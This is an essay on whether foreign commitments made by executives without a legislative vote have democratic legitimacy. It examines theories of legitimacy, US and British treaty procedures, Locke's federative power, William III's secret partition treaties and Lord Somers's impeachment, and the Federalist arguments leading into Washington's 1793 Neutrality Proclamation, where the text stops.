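# Foreign-Policy Commitments Made by Executives Alone and Their Democratic Legitimacy

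## Executive commitments, and what democratic legitimacy asks of them

An executive commitment is a promise to another state that a president, a prime minister or their officials make without a legislative vote on that promise. Such commitments are old and very common. William III of England made secret treaties about the Spanish succession around 1700, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made commitments on artificial intelligence in 2026. An executive commitment is legal if its maker acted within the powers that domestic and international law confer. It can be legal and still lack democratic legitimacy, which requires that citizens have good reason to accept the commitment as made in their name, because of who authorized it and what control remains over it.

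The words "on that promise" matter because the US Congress often passes a statute that lets the president conclude agreements on some subject, and the agreements follow years later with no further vote. Those agreements still count as executive commitments, even though Congress authorized them in general terms.

### Legitimacy as a standard and as a belief

Theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses, one sociological and one moral. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people living under it believe in its authority (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish an institution that has the right to rule, which is the moral sense, from one that people merely think has it.

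Democratic legitimacy, as defined above, is a moral concept. Polls can't settle whether a promise has it, because voters may like a promise whose text they have never seen, or dislike one that their representatives debated for months and approved. Polls are still relevant, though. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of their own beliefs, and on that view, what citizens consider proper procedure matters a good deal.

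Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, defines a legitimate process as one that creates "content-independent" duties, meaning duties that come from the source of a decision and not from its merits. For example, someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch has a duty to turn up because they promised, even if the lunch will be dull. Similarly, if a foreign commitment is legitimate, a citizen or incoming government that considers it a mistake still has some reason to honor it.

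Buchanan and Keohane reject what they call the "Pedigree View," which holds that whatever states create through the recognized procedures of international law is legitimate. Many states are undemocratic and abuse their own people, they argue, so their consent has no legitimacy to pass on. They think consent by democracies is better but still insufficient. A weak state may have no realistic choice about joining an institution, and the chain of delegation from citizens to the officials who act there is so long that the popular will has only a nominal effect. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which issue rules year after year, and a single promise between two governments is a smaller thing. But their point about delegation also applies to a promise that officials negotiate under a general grant of power, since it too sits at the end of a long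 chain.

Christiano is more favorable to state consent, for a democratic reason. States remain by far the most important means of making large-scale political power accountable to people, so if individuals are to have any say in international arrangements, they will have it mostly through their states. The force of state consent therefore comes from the say it gives individuals, and it has that force only if the consenting state is highly representative of its people. This condition leaves open which branch of government has to speak for the people, and most of the disagreement about executive commitments is about that question.

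### The forms a commitment can take

American law classifies commitments by who must approve them. The table uses the categories that Mulligan (2023) sets out for members of Congress in *International Law and Agreements*, and adds the British treaty for comparison.

| Form | Vote | Binding in international law | Effect on domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Yes | Self-executing provisions rank with federal statutes; the rest need an act of Congress |
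| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses, either in advance or on the finished text | Yes | Depends on its terms and on the statute behind it |
| Agreement made under an earlier treaty | None beyond the Senate's vote on that treaty | Yes | Depends on its terms |
| Sole executive agreement | None | Yes | Limited; clearest in settlements of financial claims |
| Nonbinding commitment | None | No | None |
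| British treaty that requires ratification | None required, but the House of Commons can object | Yes | None until Parliament legislates |

International lawyers call every binding agreement between states a "treaty". A sole executive agreement, which a US president makes on presidential authority alone, therefore binds the country under international law just as a treaty approved by 67 senators does.

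The name "congressional-executive agreement" can mislead. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement after negotiators had finished it, so members knew what they were voting for, but Congress has far more often voted in advance. The practice began in 1792, when a statute let the postmaster general arrange the exchange of mail with foreign post offices, and later statutes became much broader. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway, in a draft article for the Institute for International Law and Justice's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), estimated that agreements made under advance authority were roughly 80 percent of all US international legal commitments. By her count, presidents were reporting two to three hundred executive agreements to Congress each year and ratifying about twenty treaties.

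Sole executive agreements are fewer but can be important, as was the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. The president's authority is strongest where the Constitution gives the office exclusive power, such as the power to recognize foreign governments. Where the power is uncertain, courts look at whether Congress has gone along with the practice, and Mulligan finds it unclear whether they would enforce an agreement that Congress openly opposed. Some of these agreements affect domestic law. When Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviet government assigned certain financial claims to the United States. In a case that Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements* recounts, the Supreme Court let the U.S. government sue for money that had once belonged to a Russian metal company, and held that the president had not needed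 to consult the Senate.

Changing domestic law, however, usually takes a legislature. American courts enforce a treaty provision directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning it works as law without a further statute. Lower courts have held that provisions to spend money, raise taxes or create crimes cannot be self-executing, because the Constitution reserves those powers to Congress. This is a strong safeguard for promises that need new laws or new money, but the obligation to the other country exists whether or not Congress acts. Congress can even override an existing treaty by statute, as ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains, but doing so puts the United States in breach. By the time such a vote comes, legislators are deciding whether to break a promise their country has already made, and some who would have opposed making it may feel obliged to keep it.

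Nonbinding commitments avoid this difficulty because they create no legal obligation to breach. Governments call them memoranda, declarations or joint statements, and have used them more often as binding agreements have declined. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) notes that the Constitution does not specify where the president's power to make them comes from, and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the issue. Nonbinding commitments can still create moral and political pressure to comply, and they sometimes set out the terms of a future binding agreement.

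Parliamentary systems distribute votes on treaties differently. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and can then ratify it if neither House objects. If the Commons resolves against the treaty, a minister can respond with a statement of reasons, which starts another 21 sitting days. The House of Lords can object but cannot prevent ratification. The UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* describes the procedure as covering legally binding agreements that need ratification, which excludes nonbinding memoranda. Elsewhere, parliaments have long had to expressly approve at least some treaties. Schütze's *Parliamentary Democracy and International Treaties* traces this rule to the Belgian constitution of 1831 and explains that the European Parliament must now consent to several classes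 of European Union agreement but need only be consulted on others.

The absence of a legislative vote also means something different in a parliamentary system. A prime minister needs the support of the Commons to stay in office, so members who are angry enough about a foreign commitment can remove the person who made it. Congress can remove a president only through impeachment. But the prime minister's dependence on the Commons also limits how much of a check a vote provides, since a governing majority rarely votes down its own leader's treaty.

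### Five questions to ask of a commitment

Five questions help determine how much democratic control there is over a particular promise: who authorized it, whether it was public, whether a legislature could have stopped it, whether a later government can undo it, and whom it binds.

Asking who authorized a commitment draws on the consent theory of legitimacy. John Locke held that nobody comes under political power without agreeing to it, though he left dealings with foreign states largely to the executive's judgment. In practice, authorization is a matter of degree. It is most direct when voters approve a text in a referendum, and less so when a legislature approves it for them. It is less direct still when a statute has already allowed agreements of that kind, and least direct when the executive relies on the constitution alone.

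Publicity matters because people cannot meaningfully agree to what they do not know about. Besson, an international lawyer who defends democratic state consent, requires that consent to be free, fair and informed. A government can hide its fallback position during talks and still let voters judge what it did, provided it then publishes the whole text. Voters cannot make that judgment if the government conceals the text or the fact that a deal exists. Timing also matters. Hathaway found that Congress and the public typically learned of executive agreements months after they had entered into force.

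A legislature's power to block a commitment is valuable even if the legislature never uses it. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, observes that a state's power to refuse an agreement gives it a say over the content. The same is true within a state, because an executive who needs the legislature's approval will drop terms that would lose the vote. But a formal power can be nearly useless if it is too hard to exercise. Congress may repeal any statute that lets the president make agreements, but the president can veto the repeal, and Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to take the power back.

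The question about later governments comes from the idea that consent has to continue. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies go on consenting to it, and they suggest that states might have to reaffirm the founding treaties periodically. But a foreign government makes concessions in exchange for a promise because it expects the promise to outlast the next election. If every new administration could withdraw freely, governments would have little to offer each other. A nonbinding commitment is easy to make without a vote and legally easy to leave, which may be a reasonable bargain between current and later voters. It is a worse bargain if leaving is hard in practice, for instance because a country has already dismantled the weapons it promised to give up.

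How much consent a commitment needs depends partly on whom it binds. On one influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with John Rawls, the point of legitimacy is to justify coercion. On that view, a promise to close an industry or ban the sale of a product needs a vote more than a promise of regular talks between two foreign ministries, because the state will enforce the resulting rules against its own people, while the talks coerce nobody. Buchanan and Keohane point out that democratic governments are accountable only to their own citizens, not to others affected by their decisions, so an agreement could meet every parliamentary requirement at home and still lack the consent of people it harms abroad.

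The answers do not combine into a single score. A secret promise that any successor can cancel has different faults from a public one that binds for fifty years, and it is not obvious how to weigh those faults against each other.

### What an election authorizes

Defenders of executive commitments can argue that voters have already authorized them by choosing a president, or a parliament that sustains a prime minister, knowing that the office conducts foreign relations. They can add that the constitution giving the executive this power is the people's act, that the statutes widening it passed both houses in the ordinary way, and that voters can respond to a bad promise at the next election. The position is an old one. Even Rousseau, a theorist of popular sovereignty, thought the conduct of external affairs unsuited to the people, although Schütze cautions that he had direct democracy in mind,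 not parliaments.

Executive commitments also have a practical defense that is hard to dismiss. No legislature could seriously debate three hundred agreements a year on air routes, drug smuggling and food inspection. A legislative vote is also not always more democratic. The two-thirds rule for treaties lets 34 senators, who may represent well under a third of the population, block something most voters want. Buchanan and Keohane grant that a modern state could not function if its agents needed a democratic decision for everything they do. If general authority is enough for most domestic administration, it seems odd to demand more for a memorandum with Latvia.

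The opposing position is that authority to govern does not by itself authorize each major promise. An election settles who will hold office by bundling hundreds of issues into one choice, and voters cannot use it to express a view on a deal that nobody had thought of at the time. Buchanan and Keohane accept that officials need discretion but call it "clearly inadequate" to say that the public has consented in some general way to whatever officials do. In the American case, Hathaway argues that senators and representatives also won elections and have their own claim to carry out the voters' wishes. She adds that a second-term president cannot run again, so the threat of electoral defeat is missing for as much as half of a presidency. On her account, when Congress authorizes commitments in advance, power is shared in form but seldom in substance.

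The subject matter of treaties has also changed, which strengthens this side. When foreign affairs meant war, peace and alliances, a separate rule for them was easier to defend. But international agreements came to cover trade, patents and river navigation, which are matters for ordinary legislation. The French constitutional thinker Benjamin Constant saw that if a king could bind his people's internal affairs by treaty, his ambassadors would become the real legislature.

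This second position requires a vote on "major" promises, but somebody has to decide which promises are major, and if the executive decides, the rule does little. Hathaway proposes two tracks. Agreements that the president now makes alone would go through an administrative procedure with public notice and participation, while others would need approval by the Senate or by both houses. This proposal doesn't require a vote on everything, and it answers the practical argument above fairly well. It is less of an answer to the argument about urgent or secret bargaining, which has always been the strongest one for executive control. The two sides disagree less about ordinary agreements than they seem to. They mainly disagree about promises that are large and hard to reverse. For those, the appeal to the next election looks weak, because the election may come too late to change anything.

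### Legitimacy from results

Both positions base legitimacy on procedure. Under a rival standard, legitimacy from results, a commitment is justified by the good it does the public, whatever the procedure. For example, people who would have died in a war may not much care that no legislature voted on the secret understanding that prevented it.

Several philosophers have defended the idea that legitimacy can rest on results. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by their contribution to happiness. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. Christiano regards democratic decision-making as the gold standard for states, but he also recognizes a "results-based ground" of legitimacy, which an institution may meet if it is reasonably effective at bringing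 about morally desirable action and people's compliance is essential to that effectiveness. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), which criticizes Christiano, goes further and argues that international law can have some legitimacy on such grounds even when it is neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement.

Christiano's own theory of consent takes account of results in another way. He holds that some aims, such as peace and avoiding environmental catastrophe, are morally mandatory, and that states must cooperate in pursuing them. A state may decline a particular agreement if it has a reasonable objection and offers a workable alternative, but not because it wants others to carry the burden. One could extend this to legislatures and say that a refusal meant to leave the burden to others should count for little against an executive who went ahead. Christiano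 does not take that step in his discussion of states, and it is risky because the executive would be judging whether the legislature's reasons were good enough.

The main problem with judging legitimacy by results is that people dispute the results and learn of them late. Supporters of an arms agreement will say that it prevented a war, opponents will say that no war was coming, and no one can know what would have happened without it. Some consequences appear only after the people who signed have left office. Citizens and legislators have to decide whether to accept a commitment when it is made, with only forecasts to go on, most of them from the government that wants the deal. A commitment can also benefit some people and harm others. Rawls and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that utilitarian accounts of legitimacy will convince only those who benefit.

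The standard is most tempting in emergencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing to act. These conditions are demanding, and the evidence condition is especially hard to meet in foreign policy, where much of a government's information about its rivals is secret and some of it is wrong. An executive who claims to meet them is asking for trust in advance, based on information that the public often cannot check.

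## William III's partition treaties and Locke's federative power

John Locke made the classic case for trusting executives with foreign policy. In chapter 12 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he called the power over war, peace, alliances and all other dealings with outsiders the "federative" power, from the Latin *foedus*, a treaty. He concluded that a community must largely leave this power to the judgment of whoever holds it, and that in practice the holders will be the people who execute the laws. In 1698 William III used the power much as Locke had described when he agreed with Louis XIV of France to divide the Spanish empire. Parliament had no part in the agreement, and many members were furious when they found out.

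### Why Locke left foreign affairs to prudence

Locke's argument starts from the state of nature, his term for the condition of people who have no common government. Citizens who form a commonwealth leave this condition only in relation to each other. Toward the rest of mankind they make one body, which is still in the state of nature, as each of them once was. If a foreigner injures one citizen, the whole community takes up the dispute. Every commonwealth therefore has a power to deal with outsiders, which corresponds to the power each person had before government existed.

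Locke continues that a legislature can write domestic laws in advance because they tell subjects how to behave toward one another. What a state should do about foreigners depends on what the foreigners do and on their changing plans and interests. Because standing laws direct foreign affairs poorly, the community has to leave these affairs "in great part" to the prudence of those who hold the federative power, to manage for the public good. The same people should also hold the executive power, since both powers need the force of society behind them. If separate people could command that force independently, the result would sooner or later be "disorder and ruin."

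The comparison with individuals explains why a commonwealth has a power over foreign affairs, but not who inside it should use that power. A person in the state of nature makes promises only for himself, while in a commonwealth some people promise on behalf of the rest. Locke addresses this in chapter 7 through the original agreement to form a society, in which each member gives the commonwealth a right to use his force to carry out its judgments. Those judgments count as his own because he or his representative makes them. This argument depends heavily on what "representative" means, because a king represents his subjects in a much weaker sense than the members of Parliament they elect.

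Locke's claim that foreigners are unpredictable is sound for bargaining and war, but less convincing for agreements on fishing or customs duties, which governments expect to leave unchanged for decades. Laws can also set limits on policy where they cannot choose it. For example, a statute could forbid alliances longer than ten years even if no one knew who the next enemy would be. Locke's wording allows for this, since he says only that standing laws can direct the federative power much less than they can direct the executive.

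The largest gap in the argument is the inference that, because no law can direct negotiations in advance, no assembly need approve the result. Members who vote on a finished treaty have the text in front of them and don't have to predict anything. Locke never draws this inference outright, but anyone who uses chapter 12 to defend ratification by the executive alone needs it, and nothing Locke says about standing laws supports it.

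Elsewhere in the book, Locke says that a legislature need not sit all the time, and in discussing prerogative he calls legislatures usually too numerous and too slow for executive work. These are good reasons not to have an assembly negotiate, but they count against a final vote only if the assembly is not sitting and nobody can summon it in time, or if publicity would wreck the deal. The argument about force is an even weaker objection to a vote. Two commanders with equal authority over one army might well cause disorder, but a treaty that takes effect only after a vote leaves the army under one commander.

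### Federative power and prerogative

Locke distinguishes the federative power from prerogative, although English lawyers counted treaty-making as part of the royal prerogative. The federative power is the power to conduct foreign affairs, which a government uses every day. Prerogative, which he defines in chapter 14 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, is the power to act on any subject for the public good, without direction from the law "and sometimes even against it." His examples are domestic. For instance, a strict reading of the law might forbid pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, but a ruler should be able to excuse the person who does it. A king who negotiates an alliance within the law is using only the federative power. If he breaks a legal rule in the process, such as a rule about recording treaties, he is also claiming prerogative.

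Locke justifies prerogative mainly by its results. He says the people rarely question it while it works for their benefit, and if they do, its tendency to help or hurt them will easily decide the matter. He also appeals to a kind of consent, describing prerogative as the people's permitting their rulers to act and acquiescing afterwards. He warns that good princes can threaten liberty, because the people let them do as they like and worse successors then cite their actions as precedents.

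Locke also denies that a law limiting prerogative takes anything away from the ruler. He argues that the ruler held the power only for the good of the community, so people who define it by statute are declaring what they had meant to grant. The same reasoning should apply to any power held in trust. Although Locke does not say so, it seems to follow that a statute requiring a vote on treaties would not encroach on the king's power.

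### The legislature's supremacy, and the exception for kings

In Chapter 13, the first in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 13-15*, Locke qualifies the discretion he has just granted. He calls the executive and federative powers "both ministerial and subordinate to the legislative," which can take them back when it finds cause and punish their misuse. The legislature holds its own power in trust, and the people may remove it if it betrays that trust.

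Two points in the chapter weaken this control. The legislature may punish maladministration "against the laws," but Locke has just explained that few laws can govern foreign affairs, so a minister might make a disastrous treaty without breaking any. He also makes an exception that covers England, where the king could veto legislation and so no law could bind him unless he agreed to it. Locke admits that such an executive is subordinate only as far as he himself thinks fit, which will probably be "very little." The king's officials, however, have only the authority delegated to them, and all of them answer to some other power.

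Locke says there is "no judge on earth" between the people's representatives and a king who decides when they meet, if the two disagree over prerogative. The people can only "appeal to heaven," which means armed resistance, and Locke expects them to do this only when a majority feels the wrong and is weary of it. Few people would revolt over a bad treaty about, for example, who rules Sicily. In practice, control over an English king's foreign commitments had to come from the Commons' power over money and from the prosecution of ministers.

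### The division of the Spanish inheritance

Charles II of Spain was childless and seriously ill in 1698. The French royal family and the Austrian Habsburgs both claimed his possessions, which included Naples, Sicily, Milan, the southern Netherlands and an American empire. William III, who ruled England and led the Dutch Republic, had just ended a long war with France and did not want another. While Charles was still alive, William and Louis XIV of France agreed on how to divide the inheritance.

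The Commons later recited the terms in charges that appear in British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 16*. Most of the inheritance, including Spain itself, would go to the young Electoral Prince of Bavaria. Louis's heir, the Dauphin, would get Naples, Sicily, several places on the Tuscan coast and the Basque province of Guipúzcoa. The Emperor's younger son, Archduke Charles, would get Milan. A secret article made the Bavarian prince's father his heir if the prince inherited and then died without children. The parties also promised to help one another with all their power against any ruler who resisted.

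The boy died early in 1699, before he could inherit. A second treaty, signed in 1700, moved his share to the archduke and added Lorraine to the French gains. The Emperor was not a party to it. When Charles II died that November, his will left everything to Louis's grandson, the Duke of Anjou. Louis accepted the will and abandoned the treaty, and a general war over the inheritance followed.

In 1689, nine years earlier, William had joined an alliance whose separate articles committed its members to help the Habsburgs obtain the whole Spanish succession. The partition treaties set that commitment aside, and William was the only person on the English side who had to agree to the change. His power to act alone made English policy flexible, but it also gave the Emperor good reason to doubt English promises.

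### Lord Somers and the blank commission

John, Lord Somers, was lord chancellor and kept the Great Seal of England, which gave royal documents their full legal authority. In August 1698 he was at Tunbridge Wells for his health, and William III was in Holland. According to Somers's written defense, recorded under 24 May 1701 in the Lords' journal on British History Online, William wrote that the French ambassador had proposed an agreement on Spain. He ordered Somers to send him full powers to negotiate, under the Great Seal, with the negotiators' names left blank, and to keep even the clerks who wrote out the document from knowing what it was.

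Somers could consult people he trusted, and James Vernon, a secretary of state, shared the proposal with three other leading ministers. On 28 August Somers sent the king their objections. They objected that Sicily would make the French masters of trade with the eastern Mediterranean, and that Guipúzcoa would give them an easy way into Spain. They also thought Milan, cut off from the sea, would be of little use to whoever held it. Somers asked what security there was that France would keep to the terms, and whether England could gain some trade with the Spanish colonies. He also warned that the country had no spirit for a new war and was more tired of taxes than ministers had realized before the recent elections. So voters had some influence on the advice William received, but only through a minister's interpretation of an election that was not about Spain.

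Somers sealed the blank commission anyway. According to the History of Parliament's *SOMERS, John (1651-1716)*, he and his colleagues were willing to leave the decision to the king because William knew so much more about foreign affairs. Somers later obtained a formal warrant for what he had done, which the biography treats as a possible admission that the procedure was irregular and perhaps illegal. It is unclear why William wanted the names left blank, since the Earl of Portland and Sir Joseph Williamson, who signed the treaty, were the obvious choices.

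By his own account, Somers heard nothing more until late September, when Vernon told him that the negotiators had signed. He then sealed the ratification, which also had blanks in it, without showing the treaty to the Privy Council, the king's official advisers. He thought showing it to them was unnecessary because nobody could alter the treaty by then. He and several other councillors did hear a draft of the second treaty read aloud, but when they raised objections, the negotiators told them it was too late to change anything. Somers sealed that ratification too, believing he had to.

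Locke's reasons for discretion fit the first treaty fairly well. Charles II seemed close to death, Louis had an army ready to occupy Spain, and Parliament was not sitting. Charles lived for two more years, but nobody could have counted on that. The second treaty is much harder to excuse, because a Lords committee found that the king's ministers had negotiated, signed and sealed it while Parliament was in session.

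Secrecy also created a problem that Locke overlooked. In December 1698, about three months after Portland and Williamson signed the treaty, the Commons voted to disband the army, including William's Dutch guards. The House did not know that the king had just promised to uphold the partition with all his power, much of which it was now taking away. Locke worried about placing the force of society under different commands, but control of that force was already divided in England because the king commanded the army and the Commons paid for it. If William had asked for approval, the Commons might well have refused, but he would have learned how much force he could promise.

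### What Parliament objected to in 1701

The Lords obtained the papers on the second treaty in March 1701, about a year after it was signed. Their committee listed seven facts on 15 March, according to the Lords journal on British History Online. The committee said that the English negotiators had unlimited powers and no written instructions, that no council had considered the finished treaty before ratification, and that Parliament had been sitting at the time. Two days later, according to the journal's next entry, the House agreed that no council had advised or approved the treaty, and struck out the statement about Parliament.

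The Lords' formal address to the king, recorded under 20 March on British History Online, took the same line. It called the treaty "fatal" and suggested that it may have prompted the Spanish king to make his will in favor of Anjou. The Lords asked William to set up a council of natural-born subjects and consult it on all important affairs, a rebuke to the Dutch-born Portland, but they did not ask for a vote on future treaties. William answered, according to British History Online, that he would always take care that "all Treaties I make" would be for the honor and safety of England, but he conceded nothing on procedure.

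The address urged William to insist on "real security" in any future treaty with France. A few peers and bishops wanted to bring in the Commons. They said that this demand implied a long war, that only the Commons could grant the money for one, and that it was improper to advise the king to do something the Commons might not fund. The Lords voted against them.

The Commons targeted the ministers because nobody could prosecute the king. They voted 189 to 182 that Somers was guilty of an offense in sealing the treaty, and then voted to impeach him by a margin of 10 or 11. In the first six articles of impeachment, which dealt with the treaties, they accused him of encouraging a partition that would damage English trade, the Protestant religion and the balance of power. They also accused him of sealing a blank commission without a lawful warrant, failing to consult the Privy Council, and sealing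 a ratification that contained one blank sheet. They did not complain in any of the six articles that Parliament had not consented. Even a House this angry seems to have accepted that the king had the power to make treaties, and to have objected only to how his ministers had helped him make them.

The sixth article comes closest to a democratic argument, because it implies that people bound by a commitment need to be able to find out what it says. The Commons said that the law required Somers to enroll treaties in the Court of Chancery as a permanent record, so that merchants and other subjects would not break them in ignorance and be penalized. Somers replied that enrollment was a Chancery official's job. To the other charges, he answered that the king's letter was sufficient warrant and that he had done his duty by stating his objections.

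No court examined these answers. The two Houses disagreed over procedure, and the Commons objected in particular that impeached lords would sit as judges in one another's trials. When the trial opened on 17 June, the Commons refused to appear. The Lords, whose proceedings that day are on British History Online, had the charges and the reply read aloud in Westminster Hall, heard no evidence, and acquitted Somers by a majority. Portland had negotiated and signed both treaties, but Tobias Smollett, in his chapter on the *disputes between the two houses*, writes that the Commons never sent the Lords articles of impeachment against him, on the pretext of respect for the king. According to the History of Parliament, Robert Harley, the Speaker, also blocked an attempt to consider impeaching the Tory Earl of Jersey, who had signed the second treaty.

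Impeachment was therefore a poor check on treaties. It came after the damage was done, followed party lines, and could punish an adviser but not undo what the king had signed. It also did not settle whether a private letter from the king was enough to authorize use of the Great Seal.

### The clause on foreign wars

In June 1701 the same Parliament passed the *Act of Settlement*, which gave the crown to the House of Hanover if William and his heir Anne left no children. Members expected a German king who might draw England into German wars. The act therefore provides that, if the crown comes to someone not native to England, the nation is not "obliged to ingage in any Warr" for territories that do not belong to the English crown without Parliament's consent.

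This was a standing law, made in advance, about the use of the federative power. It limited what the king's signature could commit the country to, without telling him what policy to follow or stopping him from signing treaties. A Hanoverian king could still have agreed to a partition like that of 1698, but he could not by himself have obliged the nation to fight for it.

The clause was narrow. It did not restrain William or Anne, and by its wording it did not apply to a king born in England, as George III later was, or to wars for England's own possessions. Parliament went further in making ministers accountable. The act prevents anyone from pleading a royal pardon against an impeachment, and it originally required Privy Council business to be conducted in the council and councillors to sign the resolutions they had advised. That rule would have made it much easier to tell who had advised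 a treaty, but Parliament repealed it under Anne before it took effect.

### Whether Locke's gap was an oversight

The legal scholar Thomas Poole (2017), in *Locke on the Federative*, argues that Locke discovered an important legal side to the federative power and then neglected it. Locke named the power after treaties, which made binding agreements its central case, and a binding agreement presupposes some law between states. His account of the state of nature supplies such a law, because people there must keep their promises. Yet when he explains who should hold the power, he talks about skill and changing interests and hardly mentions legal duty. In *The script of alliance*, a later version of the paper, Poole (2021) softens this charge, saying that Locke seems to downplay the legal side "on one reading."

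Poole also argues that the federative power would fit better with the legislature, because it commits the whole community and the executive is an inferior office in Locke's system. Poole suggests that Locke gave it to the executive partly because his contemporaries saw all such powers as belonging to the prince. James Madison later refused to treat Locke as an authority on the question. Treating foreign affairs as a branch of prerogative would be no better, because prerogative is for emergencies and foreign affairs are continuous. Poole concludes that Locke leaves the people with no remedy except rebellion. This goes a little too far, because chapter 13 lets the legislature take the power back and punish those who misuse it. But that remedy fails where the executive can veto laws, so the criticism is fair for the England that Locke knew.

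Poole's best evidence that Locke could have done more is Henry Neville, a republican who wrote *Plato Redivivus* around 1681. Neville agreed that foreign affairs need speed, judgment and sometimes secrecy, and that a king should keep a part in them. But he proposed moving the royal powers over foreign affairs, the armed forces, appointments and public money to four separate councils. The king or his representative would chair each council, but the councils would answer to Parliament, and their members would serve short terms that nobody could extend. He also suggested safeguards to stop the king from bribing or intimidating the members.

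No one tried the scheme, so one can only guess whether such a council would have stood up to William. The scheme does show that secrecy and executive control can be separated. The council could have considered the French proposal in August 1698 without telling the whole of Parliament, and its members, unlike Somers, would not have owed their places to the king. The Lords' address of 1701 asked for much less, because it would have let the king choose the councillors. Neville's councils would still have fallen short of public consent, since voters would have known no more about the treaty than they did under William.

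The historian Mark Goldie sees less of an oversight here. He reads Locke as a critic of absolute monarchy who also defended an active executive and supported the new English state, which taxed and borrowed heavily to fight its wars. On this reading, the community authorizes the executive and federative powers just as it authorizes the legislature, defense against foreign enemies requires a ruler with independent discretion, and practical judgment is as much a part of Locke's politics as lawmaking.

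Goldie's reading fits chapter 12 well and gives a serious answer to who authorized William. The community did, when it set up a government with power over foreign affairs. But Locke attached conditions to that grant. A trustee can have wide discretion and still owe an account of how he used it, and in 1700 William's ministers gave Parliament no account of a treaty they were signing while it sat. William's discretion to negotiate with Louis did not require keeping the treaty from Parliament once the terms were final, unless disclosure would have destroyed the agreement. He could have argued that it would, since Spain and the Emperor both had reason to resist, but he would have been asking Parliament to accept his judgment on that as well.

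## Hamilton and Madison on the Neutrality Proclamation and the Jay Treaty

The US Constitution divided the power that William III had used alone. Presidents share the treaty power with the Senate, and only Congress can declare war. The Constitution does not mention any federal promise to a foreign state other than a treaty, and it does not specify who decides, outside a lawsuit, what an existing treaty requires. In the 1790s Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, who had defended the Constitution together, fell out over how to fill these gaps.

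### The case for secrecy and dispatch

John Jay had run American foreign affairs before the Constitution existed. In *The Federalist 64* (1788), one of the newspaper essays that he, Hamilton and Madison wrote to win support for ratification, he gave two reasons for letting the president control negotiations. Some informants will trust a president to keep a secret but not the Senate, let alone a large popular assembly. Diplomatic opportunities also pass quickly, because a lost battle or a prince's death can turn a favorable situation into a bad one.

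Jay limited this argument himself. He wrote that the matters most in need of secrecy and speed are usually "preparatory and auxiliary measures," which are important only because they help negotiators reach their goals. He added that the president could manage these alone and could convene the Senate whenever something required its consent. Jay was describing how to conduct negotiations, and he assumed that senators would vote on the outcome.

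Jay had separate reasons for keeping that vote away from a popular assembly. He thought its members would come and go too quickly to master the subject, while senators served long, staggered terms. He also liked having state legislatures choose senators and special electors choose the president, since he considered such bodies better judges of character than voters at large. Voters therefore authorized treaties only indirectly, by helping to choose the state legislators who chose the senators who voted on them.

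Some critics objected that treaties would have the force of law, so only lawmakers should make them. Jay answered that court judgments bind people too, and that the people may give the treaty power to whichever body they choose. His answer is good on legality but weaker on legitimacy, because courts mostly apply existing rules, while a treaty can create new ones. Other critics wanted Congress to be able to repeal treaties at will. Jay replied that a treaty is "only another name for a bargain," and that no nation would accept one that bound the United States only as long as Americans liked. If he was right, the vote before ratification matters more, because later voters will find the treaty hard to escape.

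Three weeks later, Hamilton addressed the complaint that the Constitution mixed executive and legislative powers in *Federalist, no. 75* (1788). He argued that a treaty is a contract with a foreign nation and gets its force from good faith. Making one neither carries out an existing law nor sets a new rule for subjects, so the power belongs "properly neither to the legislative nor to the executive," though it is closer to the legislative. Hamilton thought the executive was the best agent for negotiating treaties, but that at least part of the legislature should help make them because they are so important and operate as laws.

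Hamilton thought it "utterly unsafe and improper" to give a president the whole power to make treaties. He feared that a president of modest fortune, who expects to return to private life after four years, might take a bribe or accept foreign help with his own ambitions, while a hereditary king has too much at stake in his country for foreigners to buy him easily. On this view, an elected executive needs a legislative check more than a king does. Later defenders of executive commitments argued nearly the reverse, that winning an election entitles a president to make them.

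Hamilton left the House of Representatives out of treaty-making because its size and frequent changes in membership made secrecy and steady policy difficult. He added that members would have to sit for long periods to approve a treaty at each stage, but this applies only if the House supervises the talks. In a manual of procedure that the House still prints with its rules, Thomas Jefferson recorded the reply that asking representatives to approve the relevant articles is no more inconvenient than asking the Senate, since the executive alone negotiates.

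### The proclamation of April 1793

France declared war on Britain in February 1793. The United States had won its independence with the help of a French alliance signed in 1778, but the country was weak, and Britain was its largest trading partner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Senate Approves the 1795 Jay Treaty* recounts that nobody in George Washington's cabinet wanted to fight beside France. Hamilton, the treasury secretary, argued that the fall of the French monarchy had released the United States from the alliance. Jefferson, the secretary of state, replied that treaties bind nations, whoever governs them, and that the country could stay out of the war without renouncing the alliance. Washington took Jefferson's course and announced on 22 April that the United States would stay out and would prevent its citizens from aiding either side. He avoided the word "neutrality," but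 the announcement became known as the Neutrality Proclamation.

Washington issued the proclamation unilaterally while Congress was not in session. In it, he told foreign governments what the country intended to do and warned Americans that they could be punished for violating its neutrality. Unlike William's partition treaties, the proclamation was public from the start, and Congress remained free to declare war. Critics objected that Washington had decided alone what the country owed an ally.

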